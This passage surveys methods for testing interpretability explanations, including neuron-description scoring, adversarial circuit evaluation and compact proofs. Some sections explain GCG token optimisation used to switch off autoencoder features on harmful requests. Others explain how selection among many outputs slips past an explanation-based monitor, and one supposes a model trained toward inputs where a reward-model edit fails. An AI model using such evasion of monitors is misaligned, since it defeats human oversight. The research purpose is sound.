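Even a high score is weak evidence about a neuron's behaviour as a whole. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about every "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake, and the top excerpts will never reveal it. Gao and colleagues mention a real feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that applied to every "stop" still got a high score.

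Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the description, and searched a large body of text for other words on which the neuron fired. They measured two things:

- **Precision:** the neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its description.
- **Recall:** 50% of the words on which the neuron fired fit its description.

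One neuron's description was "days of the week". It did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across the 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall, so among high-scoring descriptions, a higher score did not indicate a better one.

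A language model wrote some of the sentences, so these figures don't measure coverage on ordinary text either. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a description that was right about every strong activation could still lose points for very weak ones.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the sampling method more directly. They took the best available description of each neuron and made it too broad by adding random inputs until it applied to twice as many, which should lower a sound score. The correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when they sampled all inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations and half was random. When they made the descriptions too narrow instead, it fell for 99.4% and 88% of neurons, respectively.

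In the mixed sample, the top 0.2% of inputs get at least 250 times their natural weight. Overly broad descriptions score well because the sample contains few inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues' best-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that this label is right when the feature is very active. But its author estimates, by eye from Anthropic's graph, that such strong activations make up less than 10% of the total. Anthropic rated the text at the median activation as unrelated to the bridge.

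Such labels may give a false sense of security. Suppose a company used a "code error" feature to shut down an AI system. If the feature often fires weakly on correct code, it would shut the system down too often. Raising the threshold for a shutdown would reduce these false alarms but miss some real errors.

The post also criticises how Anthropic displayed examples. Anthropic divided the range of activation strengths into equal intervals and showed some examples from each, so an interval near the top might contain only 0.4% of the activations but take up as much of the page as one with most of them. The author asked Anthropic to publish each interval's share of the activations, which is the stratum weight.

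A commenter replied that strength matters as well as frequency, since removing weak activations raises the model's loss less than removing strong ones. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength. An invented feature shows how much difference this makes:

| Activation level | Share of activations | Average strength | Share of total strength | Description fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
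| Strong | 5% | 0.70 | 29% | 95% |
| Medium | 15% | 0.30 | 38% | 50% |
| Weak | 80% | 0.05 | 33% | 2% |

The description fits 14% of activations if all count equally, and 47% if they are weighted by strength. A test on strong activations alone would give 95%. Equal weighting is appropriate for someone who wants to know what it means when the feature fires. Weighting by strength is probably closer to the feature's effect on the model, but weak activations are still not negligible. *Linear explanations for individual neurons* reports that in an image classifier, accounting for most of a neuron's effect on performance required a large share of its inputs, not just those with the highest activations.

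Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own autoencoders, where many randomly chosen activations of the features, especially in GPT-4, do not yet fit a single meaning.

### Tests across the range of activations

Later tests deliberately sampled weak activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scored descriptions of more than 500 autoencoder features. They sorted each feature's activations by strength, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and took ten examples from each. They added 100 examples in which the feature was inactive, then asked a language model to tell the active examples from the inactive ones using the description.

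Descriptions written from the strongest activations were specific and good at ruling out inactive examples, but they were less accurate on weaker activations, particularly in the lowest groups. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range were more accurate on those weaker activations, though some were too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only the strongest activations would not have shown this difference. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one of their scoring methods, which also samples active examples from different activation levels.

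Because the ten groups are equally large, a simple average across them gives every activation the same weight. However, half of the test examples are active, whereas Paulo and colleagues say that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant text.

A description that recognises 80% of active examples and rules out 95% of inactive ones would be right 87.5% of the time on the balanced test. But if the feature is active in only 0.01% of passages in ordinary text, about one in 600 of the passages the description picks out there would activate the feature. A sample of 100 inactive examples is far too small to show whether a description makes false predictions rarely enough to be useful on ordinary text. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, also warns that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision. For the "don't stop" feature, a better test would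 include a stratum of sentences with "stop" in other phrases.

Weighted sampling can make such tests affordable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), paid raters judged whether images fit the descriptions of neurons in vision models. Having three people label every image for a single description would have cost about $600, but a small uniform sample would often contain no image that fit. The researchers used a cheap model to guess which images fit the description, and sampled images more often when this guess and the neuron's activation suggested that they would affect the score. They corrected for the uneven selection by weighting each image by p/q, as in importance sampling. Every image had some chance of being selected, in case the model was wrong.

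This sampling method reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. The raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If one image in 1,000 fits a description and errors are random, a single rater would wrongly accept about 150 images for every one accepted correctly. Combining several ratings with an estimate of how likely each image was to fit reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two methods lowered the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

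## Searching for inputs on which an explanation fails

Random sampling seldom finds failures that are both rare and unexpected, and strata only help with kinds of input that researchers have already thought of. Another approach is to look for failures deliberately. Researchers call this adversarial testing, but they use the term for three different procedures:

| Procedure | How it works | What it can establish |
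|---|---|---|
| Worst cases of a random sample | Draw inputs at random and examine the largest mismatches | How large mismatches get on the distribution sampled, apart from a small share of inputs |
| Optimised inputs | Change an input step by step to increase the mismatch | That at least one failure exists |
| Worst-case ablation | Keep the input and choose the most damaging values for the parts that the explanation calls unimportant | Whether those parts can affect the output after all |

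Suppose a circuit for the Mary and John sentences fails whenever the sentence mentions a wedding, which happens in one sentence in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has only about a 10% chance of including one. A search that changes one word at a time might soon turn "shop" into "wedding", but it wouldn't show how rarely sentences mention weddings. A worst-case ablation would keep the sentence the same and search for damaging values to feed into the circuit from the rest of the model.

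### The worst cases of three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases of the indirect object, greater-than and Python documentation (docstring) circuits. The first two come from GPT-2 small, and the third comes from a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary ("clean") inputs and 1,000 "corrupted" ones. A corrupted indirect object sentence, for instance, has three unrelated names. They then:

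1. ran the full model on a clean input
2. ran the circuit on the same input, with everything outside the circuit taking its values from a corrupted input
3. calculated the KL divergence between the two outputs.

The researchers paired every clean input with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs per task. They also ran a version that matched the pairs the way the circuits' discoverers had. For example, the two sentences in a matched indirect object pair mention the same place and the same object.

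| Task | Pairing | Mean KL divergence | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 7.33 | 9.97 |

Free pairing raises the mean for the indirect object task almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the published account of this circuit does not involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. That makes free pairing a reasonable test of the account, but the matched figures better indicate how the circuit performs under the conditions for which its discoverers proposed it. Even with matched pairs, the worst indirect object pair is more than 15 standard deviations above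 the mean.

The sizes of the free-pairing figures also need some caution, and the examples themselves are safer evidence. In two of the ten worst indirect object pairs, the circuit's most likely token is the same name as the model's. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit must give that name a probability of at least 1/50,257, and giving it too low a probability can add at most 10.8 nats to the divergence. Yet both pairs have a listed divergence above 13.

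### Kisses, necklaces and a parameter called "file"

Of the ten worst freely paired indirect object sentences, four are about giving a basketball, four a kiss and two a necklace. In the worst one, Sean gives the basketball, and the model correctly continues with "Tiffany", while the circuit ranks "them" higher.

These ten pairs are less varied than they look, because four share a clean sentence and five share a corrupted one. But the ten worst matched pairs show a similar pattern. Seven involve kisses or necklaces, although these are only two of the eight equally likely objects, and in all ten the circuit predicts the giver's name instead of the receiver's. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the freely paired results by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, though it also did badly on some other combinations of object and place.

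They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. They did not look for those parts, so this is still a hypothesis.

In the docstring task, the model reads a Python function and has to name the next parameter that its documentation should describe. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function whose parameters include "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", which does not appear in the clean input.

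This failure comes from the values the researchers supplied to the ablated parts, so it is closer to a worst-case ablation than to a failure on an unusual input. The full model would never produce this failure, because it never receives the corrupted function. The failure still shows that information about parameter names can reach the output along paths outside the circuit.

The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst freely paired cases, its top prediction matched the model's. The worst cases combine a clean year such as 1694, after which only five endings are possible, with a corrupted year ending in 01, after which nearly every ending is possible. This mismatch is easy to predict, unlike the failures on inputs involving kisses.

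### A bound on the 99th percentile

The maximum tends to rise with the number of inputs drawn, because each new input is another chance of an extreme value. Percentiles are more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a way to put an upper bound on them. To find a value that at least 99% of divergences do not exceed, researchers can:

1. draw 1,049 independent inputs and calculate the divergence on each
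2. sort the divergences from lowest to highest
3. add a safety margin of 0.005 to 0.99 and take the value 99.5% of the way up the list, which is the sixth largest.

This value is too low only if five or fewer of the 1,049 divergences come from the top 1% of the distribution. On average, 10.49 of them would. The chance of getting five or fewer is just under 5%, so the bound holds with 95% confidence. For a sample of n inputs and a percentile p, written as a fraction:

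confidence = the probability that fewer than (p + margin) × n of the inputs fall below the true percentile

A larger margin requires fewer inputs but gives a looser bound. With 299 inputs, the largest divergence is itself an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%.

The calculation assumes independent draws, but the million pairs in the free pairing are not independent, because each sentence occurs in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting the pairs as 1,000 draws, which gives 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin.

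Even a correct bound leaves out the worst 1% of inputs, on which the divergence could be far higher. It also holds only for the distribution sampled. Sentences about a kiss make up an eighth of the data, so if every sentence above the bound were about a kiss, up to 8% of the kiss sentences could exceed it. More generally, if a new distribution gives some inputs up to c times their old weight, up to c% of its inputs could exceed the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing once c reaches 100.

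Testing on sampled inputs puts no bound on an explanation's error for inputs outside the sampled distribution. For example, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what the circuit would do on a prompt in which Mary plans to give someone an atomic bomb. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits often fail even on another variant of the same task.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. Researchers use a set of examples to find a circuit, and adding, removing or replacing a few of them can change the result unpredictably. The method certifies that a circuit is stable under such changes, but a stable circuit could still match the model poorly on new inputs.

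### The model's own mistakes

Some failures are easy to find without optimisation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, separated the prompts a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. They tested the original indirect object circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit, using mean ablation. The circuits gave the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

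Random guessing between the two names would match half of the model's mistakes. The circuits match fewer because they usually give the right answer when the model is wrong.

When a model rarely makes mistakes, overall agreement hardly reflects whether a circuit reproduces them. In one test set, GPT-2 small made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts, or 0.9%. A circuit that matched 99.5% of the correct answers but only 14.2% of the mistakes would agree with the model on 98.8% of prompts. Matching every mistake would raise that figure by only 0.7 percentage points.

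Mistakes also tend to be close decisions, which are easily reversed, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that had similar margins. This narrowed the gap on several sets of science questions, but it remained for every indirect object circuit. The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. For one model and set of science questions, mistakes made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the mistakes.

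The original indirect object circuit matched 14.2% of the mistakes in the test set. Restoring selected attention heads at particular positions in the sentence raised this to 75.1% and lowered the circuit's agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. Restoring random heads, or just shifting the output towards the giver's name, worked less well. These results are good evidence that the original circuit left out computations that lead to specific mistakes.

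### Optimising inputs against features

To find failures that no dataset contains, researchers can optimise the input itself. This is difficult with text because tokens are discrete, so there is no small step from "shop" to "wedding". A common method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which other researchers developed to make language models give harmful answers. It works as follows:

1. Use the model's gradients to estimate how replacing each token would change the quantity of interest.
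2. Run the model on a batch of promising replacements.
3. Keep the best one and repeat.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted this method to switch autoencoder features on or off by changing or adding only one token. In their main test, on harmful requests to Gemma2-9B, they manipulated over 60% of their chosen features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active on the original request, probably because many of these never fire on any input.

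The model itself seemed less affected. A simple classifier trained on its activations missed only 0.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. So someone who relied on the features could interpret a request differently even though the model still represented it as harmful. But the classifier tested only one broad concept. Changing a single token can also change what a sentence means, in which case some features ought to change.

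Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, instead searched for the text that activates a feature most strongly. Such text can show what a feature responds to beyond the examples in a dataset. They tested 486 features in Gemma 2 2B and compared each result with the strongest activation in a dataset, since a stronger dataset example would mean the search had missed something.

These searches often get stuck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest dataset activation. Their own method develops several groups of prompts separately so that they don't all converge on the same solution, and it found a stronger activation than GCG for 70% of the features. If a search finds no input on which an explanation fails, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, since another attempt or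 a better method might find one.

Optimised text can also support an explanation. Three people rated how clearly the results for 60 features showed the expected pattern. GCG often produced gibberish, but when its text activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example did, the raters could usually recognise the pattern.

A simpler way to test a written description is to write text that fits it and check whether the feature fires. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia describes a feature as responding to web development instructions. Text written from that description did not activate the feature at all, because it responds to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these two cases to demonstrate its own method, so they don't show how often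 descriptions fail. *SAGE* (2025) makes such tests part of writing a description, using an AI agent that proposes several descriptions, tries them on new inputs and revises them.

### The worst ablation that an explanation permits

Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ablations when they train and test their weight decomposition.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same idea to prove how accurate a model is. They assume the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. If the model would still give the right answer with those values, its real answer must be right too.

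"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so all of them could be checked, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average. According to the paper's explanation, the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

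| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Relying more on the explanation makes the proof shorter but weakens the guarantee. The explanation leaves out many small effects, which mostly do little harm in the real model. But a proof that doesn't track how these effects combine has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The guaranteed accuracy can then fall close to zero even for a model that is almost always right. A poor worst-case result may therefore reflect gaps in the proof more than how well the explanation describes normal behaviour.

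*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to find circuits in small image models. Each circuit's output had to stay within a set tolerance of the model's for every small change to a group of images. Circuits tested only on samples met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verifier always met it and were only slightly larger. But on one dataset they took about 50 minutes each to find, compared with less than a second for circuits tested only on samples.

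Hadad and colleagues also required circuits to keep working when the ablated components took any value that slightly changed images could produce. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases. Both guarantees hold only for images close to the chosen ones, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

### Whether such failures matter in real use

One objection is that many of these failures are irrelevant. People rarely type the gibberish that GCG produces, and a deployed model never runs with half its parts set to values computed from another sentence. An explanation that fails only in such cases could still account for almost everything users see.

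Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that selection and deliberate attacks can find edge cases that random use would not. For example, developers might edit a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, so that it fits human values better. Training might then push the other model towards the unusual answers on which the edit doesn't work. They acknowledge that this is speculation until someone builds a safety measure from such circuits.

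Selection can have this effect even if no one understands a monitor's weakness or designs an output to exploit it. A monitor based on an explanation might miss one harmful output in 1,000. A system that generates 1,000 independent versions of a harmful output, and uses any version that gets past this monitor, will succeed 63% of the time.

The objection is therefore reasonable when the aim is to describe ordinary use, but much weaker when someone benefits from making the explanation fail. Even then, attackers face practical limits. GCG needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for closed models. Attackers can instead develop an input on an open model and try it on a closed one, but Li and colleagues found that their attacks on whole sets of features were notably less effective on other models, though they still had some effect.

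### Why a search success rate is not a frequency

The success rate of a search is the share of attempts in which it finds a failure. It doesn't measure how often the explanation fails in use. For example, a search by Li and colleagues could switch off about 90% of the features they chose. But when they had a language model rewrite each input in 50 ways, replacing one word with a synonym each time, none of the rewrites switched off any of the chosen features, although they altered about 30% of the most active features overall.

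The two results are compatible because a search makes many attempts and reports the best one. Li and colleagues tested about 1,000 candidate changes at each position, in ten rounds of 100. With that many attempts, random guessing would succeed 90% of the time if each change had a 0.23% chance of working. With the same chance per change, 100 attempts would succeed 21% of the time and 10,000 would almost always succeed, so the success rate depends on how long researchers search. GCG also chooses its candidates better than chance, so the frequency among random changes could be lower than 0.23%. Random changes are also a poor model of what users write.

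Importance sampling can't correct for this, because a search like GCG doesn't provide the probability of drawing each input. Researchers can instead look for a pattern in the failures, such as sentences about kisses, and treat the inputs that fit it as a stratum. If such sentences make up 2% of real inputs and the explanation fails on 30% of a random sample of them, these failures occur on about 0.6% of all real inputs, regardless of how quickly the search found the first failure.

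## Different explanations with the same coverage

A model offered as its own explanation has 100% coverage on any set of inputs, and so does a table listing the model's output for each input, but both are of little use as explanations. They reproduce everything the model does on those inputs, including its mistakes and rarest behaviours, so even an exhaustive search would find no input where either fails.

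Both are too large. Gross and colleagues studied models that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and for these models the table would have 16.8 million rows. The rule "pick the largest number" fits on one line and almost always gives the same answer as the models. To tell an explanation from a copy, readers need another measure besides coverage, such as the explanation's length or the computation needed to use it.

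Real explanations can have the same fault. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises an earlier study of networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division. That study described one such network by running it on every input. The description was as large as the computation itself, so it compressed nothing, and the method would not work for larger inputs.

One way to combine the two figures is to charge an explanation for its errors. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, score explanations by faithfulness and complexity. They draw on the principle of minimum description length, which favours the description that needs the fewest bits in total. Suppose that a model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gets 50 of the 10,000 sums wrong. It takes about 13.3 bits to pick out one pair of numbers and 7.6 bits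 to state an answer. If the rule "it adds" takes 100 bits to write down, the totals are:

| Explanation | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all 10,000 answers | 100% | 76,400 bits |
| "It adds" | 99.5% | 100 bits |
| "It adds", plus a list of the 50 wrong answers | 100% | 1,150 bits |

The table and the rule with exceptions have the same coverage, but the table is 66 times longer. If the 50 mistakes had a common cause, such as a failure to carry a digit, a few more words might replace the list of exceptions. These lengths depend on the language of the description, since "it adds" is short only for readers who know what addition is.

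### Equivalent mechanisms

Short explanations with perfect coverage can still disagree about how a model works. For example, a model that sorts lists could be explained as using Quicksort, which splits the list around a chosen item and sorts each side, or Mergesort, which sorts two halves and then merges them. Both explanations predict the same output for every list.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses this example to show that causal scrubbing tests what a part of a model computes but not how. If the hypothesis is that the part sorts a list, it would pass whichever method the part uses, so a researcher who has Mergesort in mind could take the result as support for Mergesort even when the part uses the other method. Breaking the part into smaller steps makes the hypothesis more specific and the test stricter. Methods that agree on the test inputs may also differ on other inputs,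 so, according to the post, an explanation is only as reassuring as the most malicious mechanism that fits it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit one small network. They trained it on "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether only the first is true or only the second is:

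| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND, that was consistent with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

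They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, swapping in the neurons' activity from another input. For 159 candidates, including some for each algorithm, every swap had the predicted effect. A perfect score on an intervention test therefore did not settle which algorithm the network used, or which neurons carried it out.

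As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These totals exaggerate the variety in one respect, because circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true totals are higher.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, so language models may also have fewer because they have to fit a huge number of tasks into their weights. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were tiny, so this is only weak evidence about large models.

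### Mappings that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention requires a mapping between the steps of an algorithm and the activity of a network. Researchers usually look for a direction or a set of directions in the activations, which makes the mapping linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes every interchange test on any network, given five assumptions:

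- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the activations at each layer identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them, itself carry out the algorithm that the researchers attribute to the network, and choose new activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

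Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used the indirect object task and an algorithm with one intermediate step, which notes whether the giver was named first or second. They tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so the score can't be evidence that they use the algorithm.

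The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% from the start. A linear mapping's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

### Ways to narrow down the candidates

One reply is to keep the mapping simple, such as by making it linear. Linear mappings avoid the extreme results that Sutter and colleagues found, and are a reasonable choice when there is independent evidence that a model stores information along directions. But a linear mapping could miss information stored in another form, such as a position on a circle, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Simple mappings also do not guarantee a unique answer. The 159 candidates in the XOR network matched each step directly to groups of neurons.

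Another reply is to test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with other names. This shows that the mapping was a product of its training data. The new inputs have to differ from the training data in a relevant way, though, because the same kind of mapping did well on new sentences with familiar names.

Researchers can also intervene more widely. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* belongs to a series on another small XOR network, in which two circuits matched the full network equally well. They continued to do so when the researchers added noise to the inputs or used values far outside the training data, such as 10 in place of 1. To separate them, the researchers ran the network on two different inputs and exchanged activations between the runs. They asked four questions:

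| Question | Activations exchanged | Did the answers separate the circuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the circuit alone restore the original answer? | Inside the circuit | No |
| Does changing the circuit alone destroy the answer? | Inside the circuit | No |
| Can the rest of the network restore the answer? | Outside the circuit | Yes |
| Does changing the rest of the network destroy it? | Outside the circuit | Yes |

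One circuit did best on both tests of the rest of the network, so the useful evidence came from the parts that the explanation leaves out. A comparison of outputs doesn't test those parts. Several versions of this circuit, with the same neurons but different connections, still had identical scores.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if all the candidate explanations correctly predict a model's behaviour on the inputs of interest, someone who only wants predictions can use any of them. But removing a behaviour requires knowing which parts of the model produce it and whether other parts could take over.

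In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation only because it has one more node than its rival.

### Compact proofs

Length becomes more useful when researchers combine it with a guarantee. A compact proof is a calculation on a model's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, in fewer steps than it would take to run the model on each one. Gross and colleagues score such a proof in two ways:

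- **Tightness:** the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.
- **Length:** the number of calculations.

Guarantees about a model's accuracy have trivial versions too, like the trivial explanations. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight guarantee but takes the most computation. Stating that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes a general framework for judging explanations, treats tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and length as a measure of its simplicity.

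Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof for the models that find the largest of four numbers. A computer can apply each kind to any model of this design. One kind simplifies the inputs. For example, in the sequence 10, 40, 25, 30, the largest number is 40, the last is 30, and the other two are 10 and 25. The proof checks simplified sequences that have the same largest and last numbers but at most one other number, such as 10, 40, 10, 30 and 25, 40, 25, 30. In a transformer with one attention head and no MLPs, if the model answers 40 for every simplified version, it must also answer 40 for the original. There are far fewer combinations of three numbers than of four, so the proof is much shorter.

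It also gives a lower guarantee, because if the model fails on a simplified sequence, the proof counts every original sequence that depends on it as a failure, even though the model may answer some of them correctly.

Shorter proofs work with only two numbers at a time and use more of the explanation. For example, they use the fact that the model's attention to a number increases steadily with the number's size and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. This allows the proof to group all the numbers well below the largest and use a worst-case assumption for the whole group.

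| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate calculations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2.1 million | 8,200 |
| Two at a time, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2.1 million | 8,200 |

The last column gives the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. Running every input leaves the whole table of answers to look up, which has 1.1 billion values, one for each of the 64 logits on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

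The averaging step in the third row addresses a contradictory assumption that weakens the guarantee. Suppose two effects both depend on the largest number. A proof that adds their separate worst cases may assume that this number is 40 for the first effect and 12 for the second. Moving the average size of the second effect into the first removes most of this contradiction, which doubles the guarantee while the proof stays about the same length.

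Gross and colleagues also found that better explanations gave tighter guarantees at the same length. Some of their proofs assume that a single pattern determines the model's attention. In the average model, this pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. A larger ratio makes the assumption more accurate, and models with larger ratios tended to have tighter guarantees.

The results support using compact proofs to score explanations. However, the proof guarantees only the model's accuracy, so it does not rule out a different explanation that leads to an equally short and tight proof. The models are also extremely simple, and Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies the number it attends to.

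### Proofs for larger models

Researchers originally had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could generate proofs from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof limits the reconstruction error layer by layer:

error at this layer ≤ K × error at the previous layer + new error

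K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 10.2, over 1,000 times the error of one layer. For a whole model, the limits are too loose to guarantee anything, but within a single MLP layer they give some information.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the neuron's response to all of them together differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Adding a training penalty on the other features raised this to 60% and made reconstruction almost no worse.

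The researchers then tested keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Proofs could be much simpler if one feature at a time were enough, but stronger penalties made the full reconstruction clearly worse.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on the explanation's error instead of the model's accuracy. They take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, and collect the resulting activations at one layer. A verifier then calculates the largest possible gap between the model and its autoencoder or transcoder anywhere in the region around these activations.

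For an autoencoder on an early layer of GPT-2, the proven gap was typically below 1 for every number in the residual stream. Rewording a sentence can change the model's activations by about as much. Later layers had larger gaps, which cannot be due only to the verifier's conservative bounds, because direct searches found large errors there too. Training an autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced the proven gap at one layer by about 90%.

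The features themselves remained unstable. Of the 20 strongest features on a sentence, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three would stay among the strongest after such changes. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since changing one word to a synonym altered its most likely next token in 21% of cases. The method also checks each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow the changes through a whole language model.

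### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest of four numbers, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the worst cases that a proof has to allow for. Ruling them out often means proving that a pattern does not exist, which is hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although mathematicians generally expect this to be true.

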